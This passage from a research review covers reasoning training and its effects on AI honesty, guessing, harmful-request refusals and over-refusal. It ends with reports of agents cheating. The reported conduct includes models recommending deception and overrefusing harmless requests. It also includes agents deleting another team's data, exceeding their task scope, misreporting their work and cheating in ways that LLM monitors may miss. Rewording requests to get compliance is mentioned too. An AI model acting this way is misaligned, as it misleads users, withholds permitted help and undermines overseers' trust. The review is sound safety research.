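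The other main evidence comes from testing whether the reasoning traces predict the model's decision. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's traces just before the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini correctly predicted 97 per cent of the honest decisions and 53 per cent of the deceptive ones. The researchers call 53 per cent no better than chance, and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect.

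The traces are more informative than that suggests. For every 200 traces, half honest and half deceptive, Gemini predicted deception about 56 times and was right 53 times, so its predictions of deception were nearly always correct. But almost half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to be heading towards honesty. Gemini's accuracy on deceptive and honest outcomes differed less when the researchers kept the first 1,000 words of each trace, which sometimes included the decision. It then identified 70 to 81 per cent of the deceptive outcomes across three models, and 93 to 99 per cent of the honest ones.

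### Why reasoning might affect honesty and cooperation differently

Deliberation seems to make people less honest. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which people lied less under time pressure. The models in DoubleBind, however, became more honest when they deliberated. GPT-4o's falling cooperation was closer to what a disputed theory claims about people, that they are generous on impulse and selfish on reflection.

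One possible reason is that longer reasoning brings a model closer to the standard answer on both honesty and cooperation, and those answers differ. Training text and safety training both contain a great deal of advice against lying, while the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma played once is to defect.

The payoffs differ as well. In Li and Shirado's games, the model could calculate that it would end up with more points by keeping its own. DoubleBind states one downside, which falls on somebody else, and leaves the model little to calculate.

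The contrast may also be partly between older and newer models. The two studies had no model in common, and cooperation hardly changed in the two newer models that Affonso tested with thinking on and off.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models two choices with identical payoffs. In the first, the model can give up 100 points so that a partner receives 200. In the second, the model is told which of two boxes is better for the partner, and if it tells the partner the truth, it loses 100 points and the partner gains 200. Each choice would have two versions, one with the points stated and one written as a story without numbers. Each model would answer every version with and without reasoning first.

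| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning increases truth-telling but reduces giving, even with the same payoffs | The trait |
| Reasoning reduces both when the prompt states the points, and increases both in the stories | The payoffs |
| Reasoning moves both choices in the same direction, which varies from model to model | The models tested |

A further version in which the model advises a player instead of playing would show how much of Yuan and colleagues' result depends on the model giving advice.

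### Honesty in the reasoning but not in the answer

A model's measured honesty can depend on how much of its output the judge sees. Code World Model's normalized honesty score on MASK was 44.8 per cent when Meta showed the judge only the final answers, and 55.5 per cent when the judge also saw the reasoning. The reasoning often revealed what the model believed, or that it was unsure, even when the final answer didn't. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made the final answers more honest, and users who see only those answers get the less honest output.

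In about 98 per cent of tasks, the model's final statement matched the conclusion of its reasoning. The model therefore rarely lied after its reasoning had concluded that it should tell the truth. More likely, the reasoning included the truth but concluded that the model should write what the prompt asked for.

Meta also used a system prompt to instruct the model to state what it knew to be true and to discuss any conflict with its instructions before answering. This raised the normalized score for final answers alone by 12.1 points, but the gain can't be attributed only to deliberation because the prompt included instructions to be honest as well as to reason.

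### A confident guess and a lie

A model that makes up an answer it doesn't know is not lying by MASK's definition, because it has no belief to contradict. Researchers call this hallucination. It still misleads people about how much the model knows, but to correct it the model has to learn to recognise and admit ignorance, whereas a model that lies has to learn to say what it already believes.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a false answer doesn't establish deception, even if it contradicts itself. It would be evidence of deception if, for example, the model changed its answer when it had something to gain.

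In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with no answer, such as a calculation that uses an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but they did so only 17 to 54 per cent of the time. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning in the failed cases, the model would often say "I don't know" and could explain what was wrong with the problem. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could also usually distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones by the end of the reasoning.

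The conclusion that the models err knowingly is probably too strong. The request for an explanation told the model that the problem had no answer, and a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. Some failures involved no false answer, because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. The clearest cases of dishonesty would be those where a model writes that a problem lacks necessary information and then gives a number without warning the user.

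### Why checkable rewards favour guessing

Ordinary RLVR gives a model a reason to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and "I don't know" earns $a$. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - c(1-p)$, so guessing pays when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}.$$

In ordinary RLVR, $a$ and $c$ are both 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more likely right than wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with pointing out that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because they score "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

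In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems with checkable answers, and measured how often each model said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions before and after training. This is close to the ideal test of the training's effect. The rate fell in all four models, including a drop from 30 to 8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of unanswerable word problems.

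They then repeated the training after replacing 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often each model gave that reply to unanswerable questions after each kind of training:

| Model | Word problems: ordinary training (%) | Word problems: 10% unanswerable (%) | Factual questions: ordinary training (%) | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable (%) |
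|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |

In three of the four models, the change did more than repair the damage. They admitted ignorance more often than they had before training, when they seldom did so. The smallest model needed a share of 30 per cent. The change also reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 per cent on a harder competition.

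The results on factual questions are impressive because all the training problems were mathematical. But Shi and colleagues tested the models on no answerable factual questions, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 per cent. The models may have learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, as the researchers suggest, or just to decline questions that don't look like solvable mathematics.

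*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that search for information. After reinforcement learning without unanswerable questions, the models declined to answer 0.5 per cent of the time. When 20 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, they declined 29 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell from 47 to 43 per cent.

### The same effect in released models

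Evidence from published checkpoints supports the same conclusion. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets that include questions a model shouldn't answer outright. In one example, a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't give the dog's weight. During Tulu 3's post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made the model better at abstaining when it should, though not when the question left out necessary details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), made it worse at abstaining.

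Training models to imitate reasoning traces had a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the instruction-tuned models they started from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24 per cent. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to help.

Longer reasoning didn't fix this. When the researchers let one of these models, s1.1, write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained just as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers, much as Code World Model's reasoning was more honest than its answers. So deliberation can make a model more likely to recommend honesty without making it more likely to admit its own ignorance.

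Reinforcement learning can also make a model more certain of its wrong answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That is a modest increase on a small test, and the model was already badly overconfident.

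Ma and colleagues then had the model state its confidence after each solution, and rewarded that statement separately from the answer. The model's stated confidence became much closer to how often it was right, and its answers were as accurate as with ordinary RLVR. The damage therefore comes from leaving confidence out of the reward, not from better reasoning itself.

Other reward experiments support this. In *TruthRL* (2025), penalising abstention increased hallucination and rewarding abstention made the model abstain too much, while a neutral reward gave the best balance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded models for passing a factual check. The models hallucinated less and learned to abstain when unsure.

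Ordinary post-training, without reasoning training, can also make models much more overconfident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B gave 97 of these before instruction tuning and 1,366 after it, and the other four models showed increases of 10 to 35 times. The Mistral models had no reasoning training, so it can't explain their increase. When a reasoning model is more overconfident than its base model, it would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference to reasoning training.

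### Whether reasoning models get more facts wrong

Admitting ignorance is only one part of factual reliability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two tests of factual knowledge. The results depended on how developers had trained the models:

| Reasoning training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
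|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning reduces hallucination. But none of the four pairs in the first row isolates that training. One compares Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, which measures only the effect of thinking, and another compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which had different post-training. The comparisons in the second row isolate the training better, because each model was trained from the base model it is compared with. Some of the loss may still come from these models repeating themselves or giving answers that didn't match their reasoning, rather than from lost knowledge.

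Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model guesses. A model that answers every question can give more right answers and more wrong answers than one that sometimes abstains. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much more hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of the full training sequence as still disputed.

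Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for stricter evidence of a trade-off, in which a single change raises reasoning ability and lowers factual reliability while everything else stays matched. They found no such case, but they stress that this doesn't rule out the trade-off. Shi and colleagues' experiment comes close, although it measured willingness to abstain rather than the accuracy of factual claims.

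Developers' own figures are inconclusive. According to Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek reported better factual accuracy for R1, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in the less capable o1. Yu and colleagues warn against combining such results into one ranking, because developers use different protocols and the company Vectara has changed both the documents and the scoring in its summarization tests. Comparisons within one company's report are safer. For example, both right and wrong answers increased from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, as would happen if the newer model guessed more readily.

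## Refusal of harmful requests after reasoning training

Reasoning training can make a model less likely to say "I don't know" and less likely to refuse requests for help with something dangerous. Measuring this kind of harmlessness requires both the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, includes questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

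Subtracting one refusal rate from the other shows how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart:

$$G = P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{harmless})$$

$G$ is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and 1 for a model that makes no mistakes. Many studies of reasoning training report results only for harmful requests, so a fall in harmful answers in these studies isn't always an improvement, because the model may also be refusing more harmless requests.

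### Safety lost to imitation, and reasoning lost to safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested a model before reasoning training, after it, and after further safety training. The original model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, and its reasoning version, s1.1-32B, was trained to imitate long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. Every example in the first set, DirectRefusal, contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Examples in the second set, SafeChain, contain long reasoning before the refusal.

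The reasoning tests were AIME 2024, GPQA's science questions, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A separate model judged the harmfulness of the answers to 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
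| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

In the table, reasoning training raised the average reasoning score by 23 points and the rate of harmful answers by 44 points. Safety training then lowered the rate of harmful answers, but it also lowered the reasoning score by 7 points with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. The title *Safety Tax* refers to this drop in reasoning score, which is an alignment tax in the usual sense. The rise in harmful answers after reasoning training is the result that bears on whether capability training makes models less harmless.

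Neither dataset produced a model that both reasoned better than the original and was as safe. Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight processors, left the model safer than the original but worse at reasoning. Training on SafeChain preserved most of the reasoning gain, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original.

Two other reasoning models also gave harmful answers more often than the instruction-tuned Qwen did. The rate was 29.5 per cent for LIMO-32B and 50.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The comparison is less direct for the DeepSeek model because, according to DeepSeek's release notes, it was built from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, not the instruction-tuned version. SafeChain didn't reduce LIMO-32B's rate of harmful answers, which went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, and the model's GPQA score fell by 8 points.

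The "harmful" label covers mild requests as well as dangerous ones. One test question asked for the "f word" in Spanish, and s1.1 failed it by working out the answer at length. A rate of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help 60 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so we can't tell from their figures whether DirectRefusal taught the model to recognise harm or just to refuse.

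### Training with checkable rewards

All of these models learned to reason by imitation. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers instead, does not make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their experiment supports this more strongly than their theoretical argument does.

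The theory treats each possible response to a prompt as a path $r$. A path has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. If training reaches its optimum, each path's original probability is multiplied by a weight $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average safety of the responses changes by

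$$\Delta_{\text{safety}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's responses.

Cho and colleagues' condition for preserving safety is that reward and safety are statistically independent. They expect this to hold when the reward is zero outside the tasks used for training. For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time. If refusing and complying earn the same reward, the covariance between reward and safety is zero and the refusal rate stays the same. But if complying has twice the weight of refusing, the refusal rate falls to a third.

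However, the proof adjusts each prompt separately. In a real model the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so training on mathematics can change how the model responds to a request for something dangerous. If prompts really were separate, training a model to imitate mathematics solutions wouldn't affect refusals either, but it clearly does. Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change when independence fails, but it can be very loose. If 80 per cent of paths earn the reward and the drift penalty is weak, the limit allows a change of up to 50 percentage points.

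For the experiment, they compared six RLVR models and two imitation models with their starting points on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after imitation. The published rates for the five collections make it possible to work out the change for each model:

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful answers (%) | MATH500 (%) |
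|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 → 13.8 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8 → 25.0 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8 → 44.1 | 81.6 → 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 → 16.9 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 → 15.2 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 → 28.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
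| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 59.8 → 51.1 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics, second algorithm | 59.8 → 39.4 | 63.6 → 57.8 |

The average fall in harmful answers after RLVR comes entirely from the two models that started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before the training. In the other four models, harmful answers rose by between 0.6 and 4.0 points. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate on the BeaverTails prompts went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, more than chance would explain. So RLVR did not fully preserve safety, although the increases were small compared with those from imitation.

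A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the RLVR models that started from instruction-tuned versions barely improved at reasoning. The two with reported scores solved only one or two more of the 30 AIME problems after training, while the imitation models solved 16 and 18, up from 4. RLVR may have done less damage partly because it changed the models less overall. It substantially improved mathematics in two other models, but neither had been through instruction tuning, so they had few trained refusals to lose. The experiment therefore includes no case where RLVR made a safety-trained model much more capable.

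The table also shows that OpenThinker gives far fewer harmful answers than s1.1, although both were trained from the same model and OpenThinker is slightly better at mathematics. This counts against a suggestion by Huang and colleagues, who noticed that harmful answers rose with reasoning accuracy across their three models. The amount a model improves can't be all that matters. The content of the worked solutions, or how the developers used them, must matter too.

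### Why the two methods might differ

A model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may stay closer to its starting point than one trained by imitation, and so keep more of its earlier habits, including its refusals. RLVR only makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, while imitation pushes it towards someone else's text, even text it was very unlikely to produce. Tu and colleagues describe evidence that RLVR mostly steers a model towards answers it could already produce.

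The drift penalty is probably too weak to keep the model close to the original. Cho and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.001 for their larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. At 0.001, the model would have to drift by 1,000 nats (the unit of drift) before the penalty cancelled the reward for one right answer. If the model does stay close, a more likely reason is that it learns from its own attempts.

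The content of the training data could matter more than how far its wording is from the model's own. Worked solutions answer every question, so a model that imitates thousands of them may learn never to refuse. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have a model rewrite mathematics solutions in its own words, train it on those, and count its refusals of harmful requests before and after. If refusals still fell, the difference in wording would not be the main cause. Comparing training on solutions with RLVR would also require two models with equal gains in reasoning.

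Tu and colleagues, who write about the hidden costs of RLVR, disagree with Cho and colleagues less than one might expect. They list safety among those costs because longer reasoning gives attackers more to exploit and can expose private or harmful material. But most of their evidence on attacks comes from released reasoning models, whose training combined several methods, and they call the costs of RLVR "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR".

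In Tu and colleagues' own test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered. A version trained by imitation left 76 unanswered, and one trained by reinforcement learning left 63. The two methods therefore reduced the number of unanswered questions by nearly the same amount. Accuracy on the questions that all three models attempted was almost unchanged.

Cho and colleagues' formula suggests why RLVR could reduce admissions of ignorance but have little effect on refusals of harmful requests. In mathematics training, the reward favours guessing over saying "I don't know". That training contains no harmful requests, so the reward never directly favours answering them. Any damage to those refusals has to be a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses when it refuses.

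### What thinking adds, and what each stage of training adds

A reasoning model could also become less safe because it thinks before answering. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off and on, using two collections of harmful requests called AILuminate and SORRY-Bench:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) |
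|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Thinking increased unsafe final answers in all four models, by 2 to 9 points, though the difference in the largest model could be due to chance. The increase was 5 to 13 points when the judge also counted harmful material in the reasoning. Users of open models can usually read that reasoning, so they can see the harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal. The 44-point increase in s1.1 is far larger than the effect of thinking on final answers, which suggests that training caused most of that increase, but the comparison is rough because the models are different.

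Latif and colleagues then scored the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B with the same judge:

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after imitation | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after imitation | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |
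| RL-Zero, mathematics only | 35.1 | 39.2 |

The Think model was already less safe than the Instruct model after imitation training. Between then and the end of reinforcement learning, it improved by about a point on one test and worsened by about a point on the other. The developers' own tests showed its safety rising over the same period. These results don't suggest that reinforcement learning made the Think model much less safe.

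In RL-Zero, the closest of these to pure RLVR, training on mathematics lowered unsafe answers by 4 points on SORRY-Bench and raised them by 4 on AILuminate, so there was no consistent effect. But the subject of the training made a large difference. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 10.3 per cent after training to follow instructions, 25.7 after code and 55.7 after general chat. (RL-Zero had no earlier safety training for RLVR to weaken.)

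Latif and colleagues write in their abstract that more reasoning increased the unsafe rate in every case. The Olmo results do not establish that reasoning caused the increase, because Think and Instruct also differ in their training data and objectives, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge. In their wider survey, they also found no strict safety ranking by type of model. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, gave fewer unsafe answers than the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on both tests, although it failed to finish an answer to more than a third of the AILuminate requests.

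Wording affected compliance far more than thinking did. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the same harmful requests in other styles, the most effective style got Qwen3 to comply at least 92 per cent of the time at every model size, with or without thinking. A model's refusal rate on plainly worded requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to someone determined to get an answer.

### Three repairs and their costs

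Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training damages reasoning because its examples come from other models and don't read like the model's own writing. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests.

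Rewriting the training examples reduced the drop in the average for all three datasets but did not eliminate it. The average fell to 18.5 per cent after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, but only to 48.7 per cent with rewritten examples. The share of safe responses to harmful requests was nearly as high with the rewritten examples (96.3 per cent against 99.5). Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, where it raised the average from 40.7 to 44.1 per cent. With R1-ACT, it raised the average from 21.1 to 42.3 per cent.

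The best result came from an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Training the adapter on rewritten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3 to 98.7 per cent, and the reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2. This suggests that a smaller change to the model can restore refusals without any loss of reasoning. Oddly, training the same adapter on the original examples did not change the three scores that make up the safety average at all, so the result needs repeating.

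The size of the reasoning losses is uncertain too. Xie and colleagues report a MATH500 score of 19.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Cho and colleagues report 77.2 per cent for the same model. A gap that large must come mostly from differences in the test set-up, such as how the scorer recognises an answer. If safety training changed how a model presents its answers, some of the apparent loss of reasoning could come from the scorer failing to recognise correct answers.

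Xie and colleagues also found that ten safety examples restored most refusals. They took this as a sign that the model already knew which requests were harmful and that training only had to activate the knowledge. Their figures for over-refusal cast doubt on that:

| Safety training of s1.1-7B | Safe on harmful requests (%) | Refusals on XSTest (%) | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
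| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 99.5 | 50.2 | 0.49 |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 89.3 | 48.2 | 0.41 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 98.4 | 50.8 | 0.48 |
| STAR-1, 10 examples | 98.2 | 69.8 | 0.28 |
| R1-ACT, 959 examples | 98.4 | 18.8 | 0.80 |
| R1-ACT, 10 examples | 88.4 | 56.2 | 0.32 |

$G$ here counts every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal. After training on ten examples from STAR-1 or R1-ACT, the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones less well than it had with no safety training, and had mainly learned to refuse more. Training on the full R1-ACT set worked much better, probably because its examples teach the model to judge whether a request is harmful and include some harmless requests. The resulting model still gave harmful answers to 40 per cent of the BeaverTails requests. Xie and colleagues report no XSTest scores for the models trained on rewritten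 examples.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning for the repair. Another language model grades each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning checks for danger, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. Each training step also includes mathematics, code and other problems. If the safety update $g_s$ would undo part of the reasoning update $g_r$, the method removes the conflicting part:

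$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If the two updates are 120 degrees apart, for example, the corrected safety update is at right angles to the reasoning update and keeps 87 per cent of its length. In Young's geometry, this is a search for safety gains that don't reduce capability.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The correction seems to have contributed little, since without it the model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on the mathematics test and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on a coding test. Before the safety training, it had scored 39.8 on that coding test. Plain reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered general ability by only about 4 points, so much of the benefit may come from reinforcement learning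 itself.

This repair raised the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless requests to the training brought this down to 22.3 per cent and lowered the safety score on two tests only slightly, from 99.0 to 96.1. By these figures, $G$ rose from 0.47 before the repair to 0.51 with the basic repair and 0.74 with the harmless requests added. However, the safety scores in the main comparison exactly match those of the basic repair, so the general score of 64.8 probably belongs to that model, which refused almost half of the harmless requests.

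Latif and colleagues tried a third repair on VibeThinker-3B. Their method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores how each responds to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored best. It also pulls the weights towards their original values to limit the change. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent, slightly below the 10.5 per cent of the ordinary model VibeThinker came from, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. But the result comes from one training run, the same grader model scored both the training and test responses, and the study did not adequately test for over-refusal.

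Several of these repairs kept the reasoning gains, so better reasoning doesn't always mean weaker refusals. The loss of refusals looks like a side effect of particular training data and methods, and developers can avoid much of it. It is still unclear whether they can avoid all of it. Sun and colleagues' repair is the only one of the three with over-refusal scores, and its best version wrongly refused harmless requests almost five times as often as the model it started from.

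### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

Reasoning can also improve refusals if a developer trains the model to use it for that purpose. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with o1 and its other early reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Show it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write out its reasoning about those rules before it answers.
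3. Keep the good responses, delete the rules from the prompts, and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the rules, to improve the reasoning further.

The resulting o1 model resisted malicious prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless ones. In one example, a user disguised a request for help avoiding the police. The model decoded the message, identified the attempt to get round its rules, and refused.

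o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests, which shows that a developer can combine better reasoning with better refusals. It doesn't show that reasoning training improves refusals by itself, because o1 also had new safety training that GPT-4o lacked. The result is also evidence that harmlessness and cooperation are separate traits, since o1 was much less cooperative than GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's shared-pot game.

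In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed work up to June 2025 and judged that leading reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as other models.

Deliberative alignment has also worked less well in small open models that learn from a separate teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models (the teachers) write safety reasoning for six small models (the students) to imitate. Safer teachers did not always produce safer students, and weak teachers seriously damaged their students. One student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its general ability after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

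The student models learned to write reasoning about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, a student responded safely more than half the time to many of the requests it had failed. Inside the model, the harmful responses looked more like those of the student before this training. So at least some of the harmful behaviour seems to be left over from the original model.

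Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight responses, picking the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. The rate of successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 per cent on three tests. Scores also fell by 7.6 per cent on school mathematics and 11.4 per cent on general knowledge, though they call the loss of general ability minimal. The method must generate eight responses for every one it delivers.

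A model can give a safe answer after unsound reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately. R1's answers were safe 94.6 per cent of the time, but its reasoning passed only 38.0 per cent of the time. After Sun and colleagues applied their repair, the figures rose to 98.8 and 73.0 per cent, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

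## Misconduct by AI agents across releases

Refusal tests begin with a harmful request. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, can do harm even when the request is harmless. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

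Agents can misbehave by cheating on a task, exceeding their permissions or misreporting their work, and one incident often combines several of these. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

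In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

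UK AISI used another language model to look for cheating in each run. This monitor may miss some cases, so UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds. If newer models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, the measured rate could fall between releases while the true rate stays the same. Cheating could also become more harmful even at a constant rate, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats.

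### Rates from one release to the next

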